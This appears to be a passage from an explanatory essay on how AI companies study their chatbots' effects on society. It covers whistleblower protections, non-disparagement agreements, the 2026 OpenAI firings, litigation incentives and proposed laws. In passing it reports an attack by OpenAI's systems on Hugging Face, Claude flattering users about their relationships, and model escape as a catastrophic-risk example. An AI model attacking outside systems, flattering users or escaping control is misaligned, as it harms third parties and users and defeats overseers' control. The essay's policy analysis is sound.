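An examiner can test a model for deception by running it, but has to study people to learn whether it makes them lonelier. That requires usage data, interviews and sometimes months of follow-up, with stronger privacy rules than a test of the model needs. Teams doing this work would need economists and psychologists as well as machine learning experts. Six weeks would be too short for most new studies, though it might be enough to review old ones.

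Companies would have fewer good reasons to redact the results. Knowing how many users become dependent on a chatbot would not help a competitor train a better model. There is also less reason to delay publication, because telling the public that Claude flatters people about their relationships does not give criminals a new way to cause harm. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce warns developers in advance about security vulnerabilities that criminals could exploit, and puts behavioural flaws, including those that affect users' wellbeing, in a separate category.

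The ban on publishing results about internal models would hardly matter either, since most effects on society come from products already on sale. The lack of access to Slack would matter much more, because Cunningham's farewell message and Kwon's reply at OpenAI both concerned research decisions that a test of ChatGPT could not reveal.

An examiner of a company's societal research would need the list of studies that staff proposed, the drafts and reviewers' comments, and the product experiments that measured whether people returned to the product. The examiner could publish how many studies the company had stopped and why, without revealing anyone's conversations. This would cost far less than repeating the research, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such an arrangement.

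### What whistleblower law protects

The best-known AI whistleblower law in the United States is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a danger. Larger developers must also provide a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

The law would rarely help a societal-impacts researcher, for three reasons. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude the researcher. Second, the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Third, the law protects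 reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists or academics.

Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot makes depression slightly worse in two million teenagers, and the company refuses to publish the result. The total harm could be enormous, but because it doesn't come from one incident, SB 53 would not protect the researcher for reporting it unless the company had also broken some part of that law.

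An older provision of California's Labor Code protects employees more broadly, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking a law or regulation. The researcher might qualify if the company had advertised the chatbot as good for teenagers' mental health, since that could be deceptive marketing. If the company had made no such claim, the researcher might have no violation to report, and so no protection under this provision.

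Anthropic's share offering opened another route for reporting concerns. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and anyone can report possible violations of securities law to the SEC. Frances Haugen used this route when she argued that Facebook had misled investors about its research findings. An Anthropic researcher could do the same if the company's unpublished findings contradicted what it told investors. The argument would be harder to make about a harm too small to affect the share price.

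The European Union's whistleblower rules can protect people who go public, but generally only if they have first reported to the authorities and seen no proper action, or have reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. The rules cover breaches of EU law in listed areas, including consumer protection and privacy. A finding of harm to society that involves no such breach would not qualify either.

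Companies also set up their own whistleblowing channels. These let a researcher complain to someone other than their manager, but the company still decides what to do about the complaint. In late 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it expected to share more about its whistleblowing arrangements soon.

### Silence agreements and dismissals

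A non-disclosure agreement can stop an employee from publishing confidential data or an unfinished study, even after they leave, though it cannot lawfully stop them from telling the SEC about a suspected violation of securities law. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism that reveals no confidential information.

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. After Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, Altman apologised and the company released former staff from the terms. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. That promise might not protect a former societal-impacts researcher who wanted to criticise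 the company's research on jobs, since such criticism might not count as a safety concern.

Three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 show how much remains uncertain. The company fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, reportedly because it believed they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that members of the safety team had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face.

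The three denied mishandling information. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they wrote that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. OpenAI accused the three of a "significant breach of trust". The company denied that their warnings about AI had anything to do with the decision to fire them, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

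Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But if the researchers did share information with an outside nonprofit, SB 53 probably would not have protected that disclosure, even if it concerned a catastrophic risk. Their colleagues could become more cautious without knowing the truth. An economist with an awkward result about jobs has even less legal protection than those researchers had.

### When research becomes evidence

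In an American lawsuit, each side can usually make the other hand over relevant documents. Internal research can therefore help prove that a product caused harm and that the company knew about it. Juries may award extra damages to punish a company that knew of a danger and ignored it.

Meta's cases show how expensive this can be. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. In Los Angeles, another jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their products had harmed her as a child. Meta disputed both verdicts. In August it settled with the states for far more. The states and other plaintiffs had relied partly on what Meta's own researchers wrote.

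A company might conclude from this that it should study less. Suppose, as a simplified example, that managers think there is a 40% chance that a study will find that their chatbot harms teenagers. If it does, fixing the problem will save $20 million in future claims, but the study will add $100 million to what the company must pay for past harm. The expected loss from running the study is $32 million (0.4 × $80 million), before paying any researchers, so a company that cared only about money would not run it.

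Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. According to documents that Meta's staff gave to Congress in 2025, the company changed its rules for research on sensitive topics about six weeks after Haugen's leak became public. In the new rules, Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that their communications might be privileged, or describe their findings more vaguely. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use this privilege to withhold some messages in which lawyers had advised researchers about findings on teenagers.

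These documents show that lawyers changed how Meta did research, not that Meta did less of it. The company points to the many virtual reality studies it approved. AI companies have shown no clear sign of retreating from research so far. OpenAI kept publishing on emotional reliance after Adam Raine's parents sued it, and Anthropic released its papers on disempowerment and lost skills in 2026. But lawyers could have discouraged other studies before they started.

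### A duty to study, or protection for those who do

Lawmakers could require companies to study their products. Drug makers must already report serious, unexpected side effects to American regulators within 15 days of learning about them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their risks to society every year and pay for an independent audit. A similar law for chatbots could, for example, require large developers to measure emotional reliance among minors and report the results.

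But a company can obey such a law by running a bad study. In the example above, suppose a fine of $50 million made it cheaper to run the study than to refuse. A weak design, with a small sample and a two-week follow-up, might cut the chance of finding harm from 40% to 5%, and so the expected loss from $32 million to $4 million. The law would then have given the company a strong financial reason to bias the design.

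The opposite approach is to protect candid research from use in court. Under American law, plaintiffs generally can't obtain the analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations, although they can still get the patient's medical records. Plaintiffs in federal court also can't prove negligence by pointing to a company's decision to fix a product after an injury, but this rule doesn't generally cover the investigation that led to the fix.

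The public would lose more than it gained from full protection of this kind if AI companies could keep the research secret. Hospital patients have their own records and often know that something went wrong. But a person who has slowly become dependent on a chatbot may not know it, and could not show from their own conversations that the same had happened to thousands of others. Without the lawsuits, the public might never have heard of Project Mercury.

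A better law would protect research only in exchange for publication. The company would register a study with an outside body before starting it, accept that body's minimum standards for sample and duration, and publish within six months of finishing. In return, plaintiffs could use the result to show that the product caused harm, but not to increase punitive damages for anything the company did before the study ended. Older documents would have no protection, so a company could not hide what it already knew by studying it again. If the study found harm and the company kept selling the product unchanged, it would lose the protection for any later harm.

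Such a law could also require companies to study a few outcomes that only they can measure. Regulators would have to choose those outcomes carefully and update the list as people's use of AI changed. Under these rules, Meta could have stopped Project Mercury if the method really was flawed, but it would have had to explain the flaw in a public registry in 2020. Parents and outside researchers could then have judged the explanation.
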